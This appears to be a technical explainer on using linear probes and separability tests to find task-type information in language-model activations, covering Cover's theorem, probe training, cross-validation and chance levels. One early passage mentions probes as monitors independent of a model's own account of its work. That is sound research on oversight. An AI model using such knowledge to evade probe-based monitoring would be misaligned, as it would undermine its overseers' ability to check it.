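# Linear probes and cluster-separability tests for task types across the layers of a language model

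## Layers, activation vectors and task types

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. Each of its several dozen layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, and anyone who can run the model can record these lists. In one line of research, researchers label prompts by task type, the kind of work a prompt requires, such as recalling a fact, doing a sum, translating a sentence or making a booking with an outside tool. They then test, layer by layer, whether the numbers for different task types fall into separate regions of the space. They usually do this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict the label from the recorded numbers while the language model stays fixed.

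Researchers probe for task types for different reasons. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, wanted to know whether a model has distinct internal procedures for distinct kinds of reasoning or one procedure for all of them. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, were interested in software agents, which have to work out whether a request needs a lookup, a calculation or an action in the world before they can choose a tool. The model's activations might show this before it has produced a word. Another motive is monitoring, because a probe does not depend on the model's own account of what it is working on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compares several probe designs for Google's Gemini models with classifiers that are themselves language models.

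### Where the method comes from

The linear probe is usually credited to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which studied image networks. Language researchers had the same idea at about the same time. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on fixed word vectors in 2015 to predict grammatical and semantic properties, and that Shi, Padhi and Knight did the same in 2016 with the internal states of a translation system. The approach then spread through language research.

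Alain and Bengio placed a linear probe after each block of ResNet-50, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The probes read the network's activations without affecting it. A probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of validation images. The error was 94% after the first block and 31% after the sixteenth and last, and it fell at nearly every block in between. Later layers compute only from what earlier layers pass on, so they cannot contain more information about the image. The error falls because the information becomes easier for a linear classifier to use.

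In that study, the probes' error on a small network for recognising handwritten digits fell from 8% to 2% across the layers before any training. Random layers can already help a linear classifier, so a good probe score alone does not show that a network has learned the distinction. The study's probes also predicted the same classes the network learned to output. Since the network's last step is a linear classifier, training pushes the final layer towards separability. A language model learns to predict the next token, not task types, so there is less reason to expect the same steady rise in separability. Separability can also fall with depth. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 language models and found that a word's dictionary form is easiest to recover linearly in the first layers and gets harder in later layers.

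### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, its embedding, and then runs $L$ layers over it. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Every token position has its own. Writing $x_0$ for the embedding and $x_l$ for the vector after layer $l$, and leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this:

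$$m_l = x_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(x_{l-1}), \qquad x_l = m_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(m_l)$$

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from the streams at earlier token positions. The MLP step, a small network, works on one position at a time. Unrolling the two equations shows that $x_l$ is the embedding plus every update from layers 1 to $l$.

A difference between task types that shows up at layer 20 may have entered at layer 3, since, as Elhage and colleagues point out, information persists in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Separability at a layer reflects the sum so far, so it does not reveal which layer introduced the difference. The individual $d$ numbers also have no guaranteed meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate the model's matrices to match, and get the same outputs. Such a rotation preserves the distances between points and the flat boundaries that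 run between them.

An activation vector is the $d$ numbers a researcher reads from the residual stream at one layer and one token position for one prompt. Collecting these vectors takes one forward pass per prompt (one run from the input to the last layer), and the model need not generate any text. With $n$ prompts, each of the $L$ layers yields a table of $n$ rows and $d$ columns. Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) print part of one such table in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*. Their labels are the levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education that ranks questions from plain recall to creative work.

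| Label of the prompt | First number | … | Last number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Remember) | 0.0047 | … | 0.0007 |
| 1 (Understand) | 0.0055 | … | 0.0029 |
| 5 (Create) | 0.0050 | … | 0.0019 |
| 3 (Analyze) | 0.0015 | … | 0.0075 |

One study used 1,128 questions, and one of its models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 32 layers and activation vectors of dimension $d = 4096$. Each layer therefore gave a table of 1,128 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 4.6 million numbers, and all the layers together gave about 148 million. Having far more columns than rows is common in this kind of work. Layer numbering differs slightly between papers. Raimondi and Gabbrielli count the output of the first layer as layer 1, whereas Sahoo and colleagues also probe the embedding, as layer 0, and so report 41 readings for a 40-layer model.

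Some newer architectures change the residual stream. DeepSeek (2026) widened the stream in its DeepSeek-V4 models from one vector of $d$ numbers to several parallel vectors, and learned matrices mix these vectors at every layer. Another design, which *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) builds on, replaces the running sum with a learned weighting of earlier outputs. In a model with several streams, "the activation vector at layer 20" is ambiguous because a researcher could take one stream, join them all end to end, or take the single mixture that the next layer receives. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) is an early attempt to apply existing analysis tools to such models. Most studies of task types use Llama, Qwen3, Gemma and Mistral models, which have a single stream.

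### Which token to read

A prompt of 60 tokens has 60 activation vectors at each layer, and the table has one row per prompt. Something has to give.

Most studies of task types use the activation vector at the last token of the prompt. Attention in these models reaches only backwards, so only the vector at the last position can depend on the whole prompt. With a chat model, the software wraps the user's message in a fixed template that ends by opening the assistant's turn, so the last token usually comes from the template. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) reads the vector at this final template token. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026) explains that for the model Qwen3 the token is a line break. Because every prompt then ends in the same token with the same embedding, any difference between the vectors must come from attention to earlier tokens.

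A second option is to read the vector at the end of the instruction. What the vector can contain depends on the order of the prompt. If the instruction comes first ("Translate the following:" and then a story), the vector at its last token reflects the instruction but not the story. If the story comes first, the vector at the story's last word is the same whichever instruction follows, so it contains no information about the instruction.

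The third option is to average the vectors of all tokens. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) uses this average to tell sentiment, arithmetic and question-answering prompts apart in small GPT-2 models. For a linear probe, scoring the average vector gives the same result as averaging the scores of every token. Averaging keeps signals that run through the whole text and dilutes those confined to a few tokens. If a 200-token prompt ends in an 8-token instruction, only 4% of the vectors can carry information about that instruction. Taking the largest value in each dimension instead of the mean preserves brief signals but is sensitive to outliers, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes. In that paper, the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, while the maximum worked best for social and governance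 content.

*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 19 ways of reducing a passage to one vector, 17 concepts and three models. Its score is the probability that a probe ranks a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it, so 0.5 is guessing. The best method averaged 0.780 and the last token 0.764. The gap was wider on concepts of medium difficulty, between 0.042 and 0.113. The first token did badly, as expected, because its vector cannot contain information from later tokens. The passages were mostly 300 to 500 tokens long, with labels such as "academic tone", and it is doubtful how far the ranking applies to short prompts that end in a chat template. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) also found no consistent winner. Averaging over the last few tokens matched or slightly beat the last token on one dataset and tended to do worse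 on another. A study should therefore state which position it uses, since a result at one position may not hold at another. The choice of position also changes how probe performance varies across layers.

### Three ways to assign a task type

A task type is a label for a whole prompt, whereas much of the older probing work used labels for single words, such as tense, taken from annotated corpora. Researchers get task-type labels in one of three ways.

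Labelling prompts by the dataset they came from takes the least effort. Sahoo and colleagues took 250 items from each of three datasets and labelled those from LogiQA 2.0 deductive, those from ARC-Challenge inductive and those from αNLI abductive, meaning reasoning to the best explanation. An αNLI item gives two observations and two candidate explanations, as in this made-up example: "Maya left her bicycle unlocked outside the shop. Maya walked home. Which explains this better: (A) someone took the bicycle, or (B) the shop was out of bread?" The prompt is labelled "abductive" because of its source, and nobody checks the individual item. Sahoo and colleagues concede that the match is rough, since ARC questions may mix kinds of reasoning. They copied this practice deliberately to show that everything else that differs between the datasets, such as the number of answer options, varies along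 with the label.

The label can instead come from the instruction. *Lend Me Your Eyes* pairs the same news text with two questions, "What is the topic of news?" and "Where did the news happen?", so only the task changes. *Entropy-Lens* (2025) adds different task instructions before or after short children's stories, with two wordings for each instruction. In *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (2026), a few worked examples ("A delightful film." followed by "positive") can set the task without an instruction.

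The third way is a taxonomy of what a prompt demands. Choo and colleagues sort requests into eight classes by whether they need outside information, whether they need processing beyond a lookup, and whether they change anything in the world. One of their example prompts, which asks the assistant to find this month's utility bills and pay the largest one first, meets all three criteria. Such schemes need rules for borderline cases. Choo and colleagues go by the literal verb, so "find a hotel" counts as changing nothing even if the person plainly means to book one. The Bloom levels of Raimondi and Gabbrielli are also a taxonomy. Those labels came with two source collections, but they apply to each question rather than to a whole collection.

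The three labellings can disagree about a single prompt. For example, an arithmetic problem from a mathematics dataset with "Translate into French:" in front of it is arithmetic by source but translation by instruction. A probe may sort such prompts correctly under one of these labellings and poorly under the other, but a study in which the two labels always coincide cannot detect this.

### Four questions

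Once the tables are filled in and every row is labeled, the claim that a model "separates" task types can mean at least four things.

- **Can the types be separated on these prompts?** The types are linearly separable if flat boundaries (hyperplanes) divide the recorded vectors by type without a single error. This is a statement about $n$ particular points and nothing beyond them.
- **Can the type be predicted on new prompts?** Here a researcher fits the boundary on some prompts and counts correct predictions on others. The result is a percentage, to be read against the score of a classifier that has learned nothing, which is $1/K$ for $K$ equally common types.
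- **Do the types form clusters?** This concerns distance. Prompts of one type should lie closer to each other than to prompts of another type, ideally so clearly that a procedure without access to the labels would recover the groups.
- **Does the model use the difference?** Here the vectors alone cannot settle the matter. A researcher has to change them during a run and see whether the output changes accordingly.

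Activation vectors can be linearly separable by task type without forming clusters. For example, two long parallel rows of points have a clean boundary between them, but a point at one end of a row is much nearer to the point opposite it than to the far end of its own row. Even when vectors are both separable and clustered, pushing them from one type towards another may have no specific effect on the model. Sahoo and colleagues predicted task type perfectly and found three clear clusters, but the effect of such a push was not reliably different from that of a push in a random direction.

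Even within one prompt, a classifier can identify the task from activation vectors that do not reliably make the model perform it. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave models worked examples of tasks such as finding antonyms or translating a word into French. Each example had a question line and an answer line. A linear classifier could tell which of 14 tasks was under way from tokens throughout the prompt. The researchers then copied single activation vectors into a new prompt with no examples. For most tasks, the vector from the colon just before the answer was enough to make the model perform the task. Vectors from most of the other formatting tokens did not reliably do so, although the classifier had also identified the task from those tokens.

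## What linear separability means and when it comes for free

When there are fewer prompts than activation dimensions, as in most studies of task types, the types are almost always linearly separable, even with random labels.

### Two classes and K classes

Two sets of points $A$ and $B$ are linearly separable if there are a weight vector $w$ (one number per dimension) and an offset $b$ (a single number) such that

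$$w \cdot x + b > 0 \ \text{ for every } x \in A, \qquad w \cdot x + b < 0 \ \text{ for every } x \in B.$$

Here $w \cdot x$ means multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding up the products. The points with a score of zero form the hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three.

Linear separability has two definitions for $K$ classes. The stricter one requires, for each class, a hyperplane that separates it from all the others. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat multiple classes this way in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*. The looser one gives each class a linear score with its own weights and offset, and assigns each point to the class with the highest score. The classes are separable if this rule makes no mistakes. The probes of Sahoo and colleagues use this rule. Suppose three classes sit at 0, 1 and 2 on a number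 line. No single cut separates the middle class from the other two, so the classes are not separable under the stricter definition. They are separable under the looser one, because the scores $0$, $x - 0.5$ and $2x - 2$ put all three points in the right class. Linear probes with more than two classes commonly use the highest-score rule, so "separable" has the looser meaning below.

### Convex hulls and the XOR arrangement

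Two finite sets of points are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls do not meet. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For pins in a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

To see why, suppose the hulls share a point $p$. The score of a weighted average is the weighted average of the scores, so $p$ would need a positive score as an average of points in $A$ and a negative score as an average of points in $B$. No hyperplane can therefore separate the sets. If the hulls do not meet, take the closest pair of points with one in each hull. The hyperplane halfway between them and perpendicular to the line joining them separates the sets.

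The standard example of two classes that are not linearly separable is the XOR arrangement, named after the logical operation "one or the other but not both". Class $A$ is on two opposite corners of a square, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and class $B$ is on the other two, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The convex hull of each class is a diagonal of the square, and the diagonals cross at $(0.5, 0.5)$, so no line can separate the classes.

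### Cover's counting theorem

Cover's theorem describes how often a separating hyperplane exists when the labels have nothing to do with the points. The theorem is usually credited to a 1965 journal article by the engineer Thomas Cover, but it already appears in his 1964 report, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*. The report lists several earlier proofs and traces their method to the nineteenth-century geometer Ludwig Schläfli.

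There are $2^n$ ways to label $n$ points with two classes. If the points are in general position, the number of labellings that some hyperplane can separate is

$$S(n, d) = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{n-1}{k}.$$

General position means that no three points lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on, up to no $d+1$ points in one hyperplane. Points drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy this with probability 1. Cover's own formula has $d-1$ as the upper limit of the sum because it counts hyperplanes through the origin. Allowing an offset adds one free parameter, for a total of $d+1$.

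Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof, which adds the points one at a time. Every separable labelling of the first $n$ points extends to at least one separable labelling of $n+1$ points. It extends to two if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are $S(n, d-1)$ labellings of this kind, and

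$$S(n+1, d) = S(n, d) + S(n, d-1).$$

For three points in a plane that are not collinear, all 8 ways of labelling them with two classes are linearly separable. For three points on a line, only 6 are, because no single cut separates the middle point from the other two. The count for four points in a plane, with no three collinear, is the sum of these two counts, so $8 + 6 = 14$ of the 16 labellings are separable. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two inseparable labellings are XOR and XOR with the classes swapped.

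Dividing $S(n,d)$ by $2^n$ gives the chance that a random labelling is separable, which equals the chance of getting at most $d$ heads in $n-1$ tosses of a fair coin. When $n \le d+1$, there are at most $d$ tosses, so the chance is 1. When $n = 2(d+1)$, there are $2d+1$ tosses, so the chance is one half by symmetry.

| Dimensions $d$ | Points $n$ | Share of two-class labellings that are separable |
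|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 of 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 14 of 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 32 of 64 |
| 2 | 10 | 92 of 1,024 |
| 4,096 | 215 | all |
| 4,096 | 8,194 | half |
| 4,096 | 9,000 | fewer than one in $10^{16}$ |
| 5,120 | 750 | all |

In high dimensions, the share of labellings that are linearly separable drops abruptly as the number of points grows. At 4,096 dimensions, nearly every labelling of 7,400 points is separable, but almost no labelling of 9,000 points is. Cover therefore proposed two points per adjustable weight as the natural capacity of a linear classifier.

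### What this means for 215 or 750 prompts

Bouwens, in *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, trained 128 layer-wise linear probes on four models, using 215 prompts from 16 task categories. One of the models, Llama-8B, has $d = 4096$. There are about $5 \times 10^{64}$ ways to split 215 prompts into two groups, and every such split is linearly separable in that space if the points representing the prompts are in general position.

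Separation is guaranteed for 16 categories as well as for two if the $n$ prompts are in general position and $n \le d+1$. Finding a hyperplane that gives each prompt $i$ a chosen score $t_i$ means solving $w \cdot x_i + b = t_i$ for all $n$ prompts at once. That is $n$ equations in $d+1$ unknowns, and under these conditions a solution exists for any targets. Setting the target to 1 for the prompts in one category and $-1$ for all the others, then repeating this for each category, satisfies even the stricter definition. The same result applies to the 750 prompts of Sahoo and colleagues in 5,120 dimensions. Someone could shuffle the labels "deductive", "inductive" and "abductive" among them at random and still separate the three groups without error, so perfect separation of the training points is no evidence about the task types.

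Sahoo and colleagues measured their 100% accuracy on held-out data, so Cover's theorem does not explain it. They also reported "hull contamination" below 1.5%. Despite its name, this measure is computed from each point's nearest neighbours, so it shows how far the classes mix locally, not whether their convex hulls meet. Testing whether the hulls meet would have been useless here, because with so few points in general position they never do, whatever the labels.

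The theorem sometimes doesn't apply to real activation vectors because they are not in general position. If every prompt ends in the same template token, all the vectors at layer 0 are identical and no hyperplane separates them. If the vectors lie exactly in a flat subspace of $r$ dimensions, $r$ takes the place of $d$. But a low intrinsic dimension, meaning the number of directions in which the points vary locally, is not enough to rule out general position. Sahoo and colleagues estimated values between 20.6 and 33.6 for their three classes, but a curved surface with that few local directions can still bend through hundreds of dimensions. For example, the points $(t, t^2, \dots, t^d)$ lie on a single curve, yet any number of distinct ones are in general position.

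A researcher can make separability harder to get by reducing the dimension first. If a method that ignores the labels reduces the 215 vectors to 50 dimensions, the chance that a random two-class labelling is separable falls below one in a trillion. A perfect split would then be evidence that the labels are related to the vectors, though that relation could still be due to prompt format.

The usual objection to Cover's count is that it treats all labellings as equally likely, while real labels are not random. 37steps' *curse of dimensionality*, a post on pattern recognition, calls such theories elegant but almost useless for this reason. The objection matters when $n$ is large, since real classes can be separable at $n = 9000$ even though random ones almost never are. It does not apply when $n \le d+1$, because every labelling is then separable, regardless of how likely it is.

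Cover also studied how far a separable training set determines the class of a new point. Call the new point ambiguous if some separating hyperplanes put it in one class and others in the other. With $n \le d$, every new point in general position is ambiguous. Even with $n = 3d$, which is 12,288 prompts at $d = 4096$, about half of the random separable labellings leave it ambiguous. Cover explicitly left out the tendency of real classes to cluster and of training methods to place the hyperplane midway between them, both of which help in practice. Measuring held-out accuracy is the only way to tell whether they help enough.

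The gap between fitting and predicting is easy to find in real data. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found the training points linearly separable in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer. Yet on one dataset, Common-Claim, their probe's held-out accuracy at its best layer was only 72% to 75%, depending on the model. They also point out that if $w$ and $b$ separate the training points, doubling both still separates them and lowers the loss in logistic regression, the usual fitting method. The weights can therefore grow without limit unless the researcher adds a penalty on their size.

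### Classes with the same mean

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) shows how linear prediction depends on where the classes are, which Cover's theorem doesn't address. Some linear predictor beats every constant predictor if and only if at least two classes have different mean vectors. A constant predictor gives every prompt the same output, such as the overall class frequencies. One predictor beats another if it has a lower expected loss, where the loss is a convex function of the prediction, such as squared error or the loss in logistic regression.

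The mean of a class is an average of its points, so it lies in the convex hull of the class. If two classes share a mean, their hulls meet at that point, and no hyperplane can perfectly separate them. XOR is an example, with both means at $(0.5, 0.5)$.

If every class has the same mean $\mu$, any linear predictor's average output over each class is its output at $\mu$. For a convex loss, the average loss over each class is at least the loss at that average output. So a constant predictor that always gives the output at $\mu$ does at least as well as the linear predictor.

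Now suppose two classes have different means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, and let $p$ be the share of class $A$. Start from the best constant predictor in logistic regression and add a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of $(\mu_A - \mu_B) \cdot x$ to its score. The expected loss changes at the rate

$$-\,p(1-p)\,\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2,$$

which is negative. Any difference in means therefore gives a linear predictor some advantage, though perhaps a tiny one, and the classes may still overlap heavily.

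Equal class means rule out perfect linear separation, but a linear probe may still classify with above-chance accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. For example, suppose class $A$ lies at 1, 1 and $-2$ on a number line and class $B$ at $-1$, $-1$ and 2. Both means are 0, yet a cut at zero classifies four of the six points correctly, while a constant guess gets three. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes the same limit for AUROC, the probability that a random member of one class scores above a random member of the other.

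The theorem is about population means, but a researcher has only sample means, which differ between groups even when the labels are meaningless. In an idealised case, 215 vectors have 4,096 coordinates drawn independently from a standard normal distribution and are split at random into groups of 107 and 108. The difference between the two group means then has variance $1/107 + 1/108 \approx 0.0186$ in each coordinate. These variances sum to about 76 over all 4,096 coordinates, so the two sample means lie about $\sqrt{76} \approx 8.7$ apart even though the population means are identical.

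The boundary halfway between these two means would very probably classify all 215 training vectors correctly, because each vector is included in its own group's mean. Along the unscaled difference between the means, a vector's own contribution moves it about 38 units towards the correct side, while random variation is about 8.7 units. The same boundary classifies new vectors correctly only half the time, since they contributed to neither mean. Real activation coordinates are correlated, which weakens the effect but does not remove it. A gap between class means is therefore weak evidence unless it is larger than the gap between random groups of the same size.

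The theorem is also the basis of methods that remove a confound from activation vectors by making its class means equal.

### Sample, population and nonlinear separability

Classes are separable in the population if a single hyperplane would correctly classify every prompt that the researcher's collection method could produce. This is a much stronger property than separability in a sample. For example, two normal distributions on a line with means four standard deviations apart overlap, so no cut separates them perfectly, and a cut at the midpoint misclassifies 2.3% of each. Yet ten points drawn from each are separable at least 63% of the time, and in enough dimensions a sample of this size would always be separable. A separable sample therefore doesn't prove that the population is separable, but if no hyperplane separates the sample, none separates the population.

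Classes that fail in both senses may still be separable after a nonlinear transformation. For XOR, one extra coordinate is enough, as *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) points out. If that coordinate is the product of the first two, the points of class $A$ become $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$, those of class $B$ become $(0,1,0)$ and $(1,0,0)$, and the score $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_3$ is 0 for $A$ and 1 for $B$. The extra coordinate has to be nonlinear, because Wei and colleagues proved that an affine map (a linear map plus a shift) leaves separability unchanged as long as it keeps distinct points distinct. Rotating the residual stream or rescaling each of its dimensions by a nonzero factor therefore doesn't affect separability.

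The nonlinear steps inside a network can make classes separable or undo their separability. ReLU, a common step, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it maps the separable points $-1$ and $-2$ to the same point. Wei and colleagues track such changes with a measure that also captures partial separability. They keep every point of a target class $A$ on one side of a hyperplane and count the fewest points of the other class, $B$, that must also be on that side. If that count is $n$, the measure is $1 - n/|A|$. It equals 1 for separable classes and 0.5 for XOR, where any side containing both $A$ points also contains at least one of the two $B$ points.

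Language models also rescale each activation vector by its own size before most computations, which is not an affine map. For example, if class $A$ is at $(1,0)$ and class $B$ is at $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, no line separates them, because the $A$ point is the midpoint of the $B$ points. Dividing each vector by its length moves the $B$ points to about $(0.71, \pm 0.71)$, and a vertical line at 0.85 then separates them from $A$. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a small artificial model in which normalisation makes true and false statements separable in this way. In the language model Pythia-6.9B, the researchers found no sign that normalisation was responsible. The distinction became linearly readable gradually, over many layers.

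If the transformation is unrestricted, separability is trivial, because a flexible enough function can separate any finite set of distinct points. A comparison between linear and nonlinear probes therefore has to account for memorisation. When Li and Subramani accounted for it in probes for the dictionary forms and grammatical endings of English words, the nonlinear probe's advantage was mostly near zero or negative. Those labels apply to single words, so the result may not carry over to task types.

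## Linear probes and held-out accuracy

Because separating the training prompts proves little, researchers judge a linear probe by its held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on prompts not used in training. This accuracy can still be misleadingly high if the held-out prompts include near-copies of training prompts, or if a researcher tries every layer and reports the best result, which will be partly due to luck.

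### Training a probe at one layer

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 prompts, half arithmetic and half translation, and one activation vector per prompt from layer 20. The researcher sets 200 prompts aside and trains a linear probe on the other 800.

The researcher first standardises each of the $d$ dimensions by subtracting its mean over the 800 training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation over the same prompts. Some dimensions of the residual stream take far larger values than others, and without this step the penalty described below would restrict the small ones most. The held-out prompts are standardised with these same statistics, which are computed without them so that no information about them leaks into training.

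The same rule applies to any other preprocessing. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) predicted whether the model Qwen3-4B would write correct code for 444 programming tasks. Di Cicco used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and fitted it only to the training data.

Next comes the fit. Write $y_i = 1$ if prompt $i$ is arithmetic and $y_i = -1$ if it is translation. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty finds the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

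$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot x_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The sum measures the probe's errors on the training prompts. A prompt with a score of 2 on the correct side of the boundary adds 0.13, one exactly on the boundary adds 0.69, and one with a score of 2 on the wrong side adds 2.13. The last term penalizes large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Many papers report the inverse strength $C$ instead, so a small $C$ means a strong penalty. Choo and colleagues fixed $C$ at 1.

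With $K$ classes, each class has its own linear score $s_k$. The probability of class $k$ is $e^{s_k}$ divided by the sum of $e^{s_j}$ over all classes. Each prompt adds the negative log probability of its correct class to the loss.

Finally, the researcher computes $w \cdot x + b$ for each held-out prompt, predicts arithmetic if the result is positive and translation if it is negative, and counts the correct predictions.

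Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows what the penalty does when $n$ is below $d$:

$$w = \frac{1}{2\lambda} \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \, y_i \, x_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the probability the probe gives to the wrong class for prompt $i$. The weight vector is a combination of the training vectors, so 800 prompts in 4,096 dimensions leave it at most 800 free numbers.

A weak penalty lets $q_i$ fall close to zero for easy prompts, so the boundary depends on the few prompts nearest to it. A strong penalty keeps every $q_i$ near one half, so all prompts count about equally. Finding out which works better on new prompts requires testing. Di Cicco compared five strengths within the training data, and the combination of layer and penalty that performed best most often used the strongest penalty.

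### Difference of means and linear discriminant analysis

If the two classes are equally common and every $q_i$ equals one half, $w$ points along $\mu_A - \mu_B$, the difference between the class means. The difference-of-means classifier uses this direction outright and puts the boundary halfway between the means. It has nothing to tune, but it ignores how the dimensions vary together. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) takes that into account:

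$$w = \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_A - \mu_B),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within the classes, which LDA assumes to be the same for both.

Suppose two dimensions each have a standard deviation of 1 within each class and a within-class correlation of 0.8. The class means differ by 2 in the first dimension and are equal in the second. If the points are normally distributed, the difference of means uses only the first dimension and classifies 84% of new points correctly. LDA weights the two dimensions in the ratio 1 to −0.8 and classifies 95% correctly. The second dimension can't separate the classes by itself, but it shares noise with the first, and subtracting a multiple of it removes some of that noise.

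A large probe weight does not mean that the classes differ in that dimension. For this reason, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used logistic regression only to test whether they could predict a label from activation vectors. They used class means to build the directions with which they changed the model's behaviour.

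LDA runs into trouble when $n$ is below $d$. At $d = 4096$ the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate from 800 prompts has no inverse. The usual repair is to add a multiple of the identity matrix before inverting. Li and Subramani fitted their linear probes by ridge regression, which predicts the labels by least squares with an L2 penalty and has the solution

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y.$$

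Here $X$ is the table of training vectors and $Y$ is the table of labels. With two classes and centred data, this gives the same direction as the repaired LDA. As $\lambda$ grows, that direction turns towards the difference of means, so the choice between these classifiers matters less when there are few prompts and the penalty is strong.

### Cross-validation and prompts that belong together

A single split wastes data, since most prompts are never used for testing. In $k$-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the prompts into $k$ equal parts, called folds, trains a probe on all but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each fold. With five folds and 1,000 prompts, each prompt gets one prediction from a probe trained on 800 others. Stratified folds each contain about the same mix of classes. If the researcher also has to choose a penalty strength, they can use nested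 cross-validation, which runs a second cross-validation inside the training folds to choose it.

Random folds can inflate held-out accuracy when several prompts share a template. Suppose 200 prompts come from 40 templates, five from each, and every template belongs to one task type. With five random folds, 99.9% of the prompts have at least one other prompt from their template in the training data. A probe can then score well by recognising templates, even if the researcher assigned task types to the templates at random. Keeping all prompts from one template in the same fold prevents this.

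The right grouping depends on the data. Mehrafarin and Konstas took many activation vectors from the reasoning text a model wrote for each question. Because these vectors are strongly correlated, they put all the vectors from one question in the same fold. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) groups documents by the search query they belong to. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter, and never let the same query word appear in both training and test data. If a study pairs one passage with several instructions, all the examples that use that passage should likewise go in the same fold.

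Choo and colleagues wrote much of their data in families of eight requests about one scenario, with one request per class, and kept each family in one split. The scenario would not help a probe predict the class, because each of these scenarios appears with every class. A probe's results on requests from the same family tend to be correlated, so Choo and colleagues computed confidence intervals by resampling whole families with replacement 10,000 times and recalculating the accuracy each time.

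### Errors by class

Overall accuracy can hide a class that the probe has missed. A confusion matrix shows where the errors are, with one row per true class and one column per predicted class. Here is an invented one for 200 held-out prompts:

| True task type | Predicted arithmetic | Predicted translation | Predicted tool use | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (120) | 114 | 6 | 0 | 95% |
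| Translation (60) | 12 | 48 | 0 | 80% |
| Tool use (20) | 14 | 2 | 4 | 20% |

The accuracy is 166 out of 200, or 83%. Balanced accuracy is the unweighted average of the three shares in the last column, which is 65%. A classifier that always answered "arithmetic" would have an accuracy of 60% but a balanced accuracy of only 33%, so balanced accuracy keeps the chance level at $1/K$ even when the classes differ in size. In the matrix, the probe misclassifies most tool-use prompts as arithmetic, possibly because the booking requests contain numbers.

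A per-class breakdown of accuracy is useful even when the classes are the same size. Choo and colleagues had 115 test requests in each of their eight classes. Their probes for Llama 3.1 8B classified 99% of requests correctly in one class and 88% in the hardest, which contains requests that need a lookup, a calculation and an action.

### Chance level in small samples

Suppose a probe has learned nothing and guesses on 200 held-out prompts from two balanced classes. Its expected accuracy is 50%, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 200} \approx 0.035$, or 3.5 points. A result of 54% is therefore nothing unusual. With $K$ equally common classes, the probability of getting at least $z$ of $n$ prompts right by guessing is

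$$\sum_{i=z}^{n} \binom{n}{i} \left(\frac{1}{K}\right)^{i} \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^{n-i}.$$

Neuroscientists met this problem earlier because a brain recording also yields many features for perhaps a hundred examples. In *Exceeding chance level by chance*, Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) used the formula to tabulate the accuracy above which guessing is an unlikely explanation. In this selection from their table, $p$ is the probability that a guessing classifier would do that well.

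| Examples | Two classes, $p < 0.05$ | Two classes, $p < 0.001$ | Eight classes, $p < 0.05$ | Eight classes, $p < 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 62.5% | 75.0% | 22.5% | 30.0% |
| 100 | 58.0% | 65.0% | 18.0% | 24.0% |
| 200 | 56.0% | 61.0% | 16.5% | 20.0% |
| 500 | 53.6% | 57.0% | 15.0% | 17.2% |

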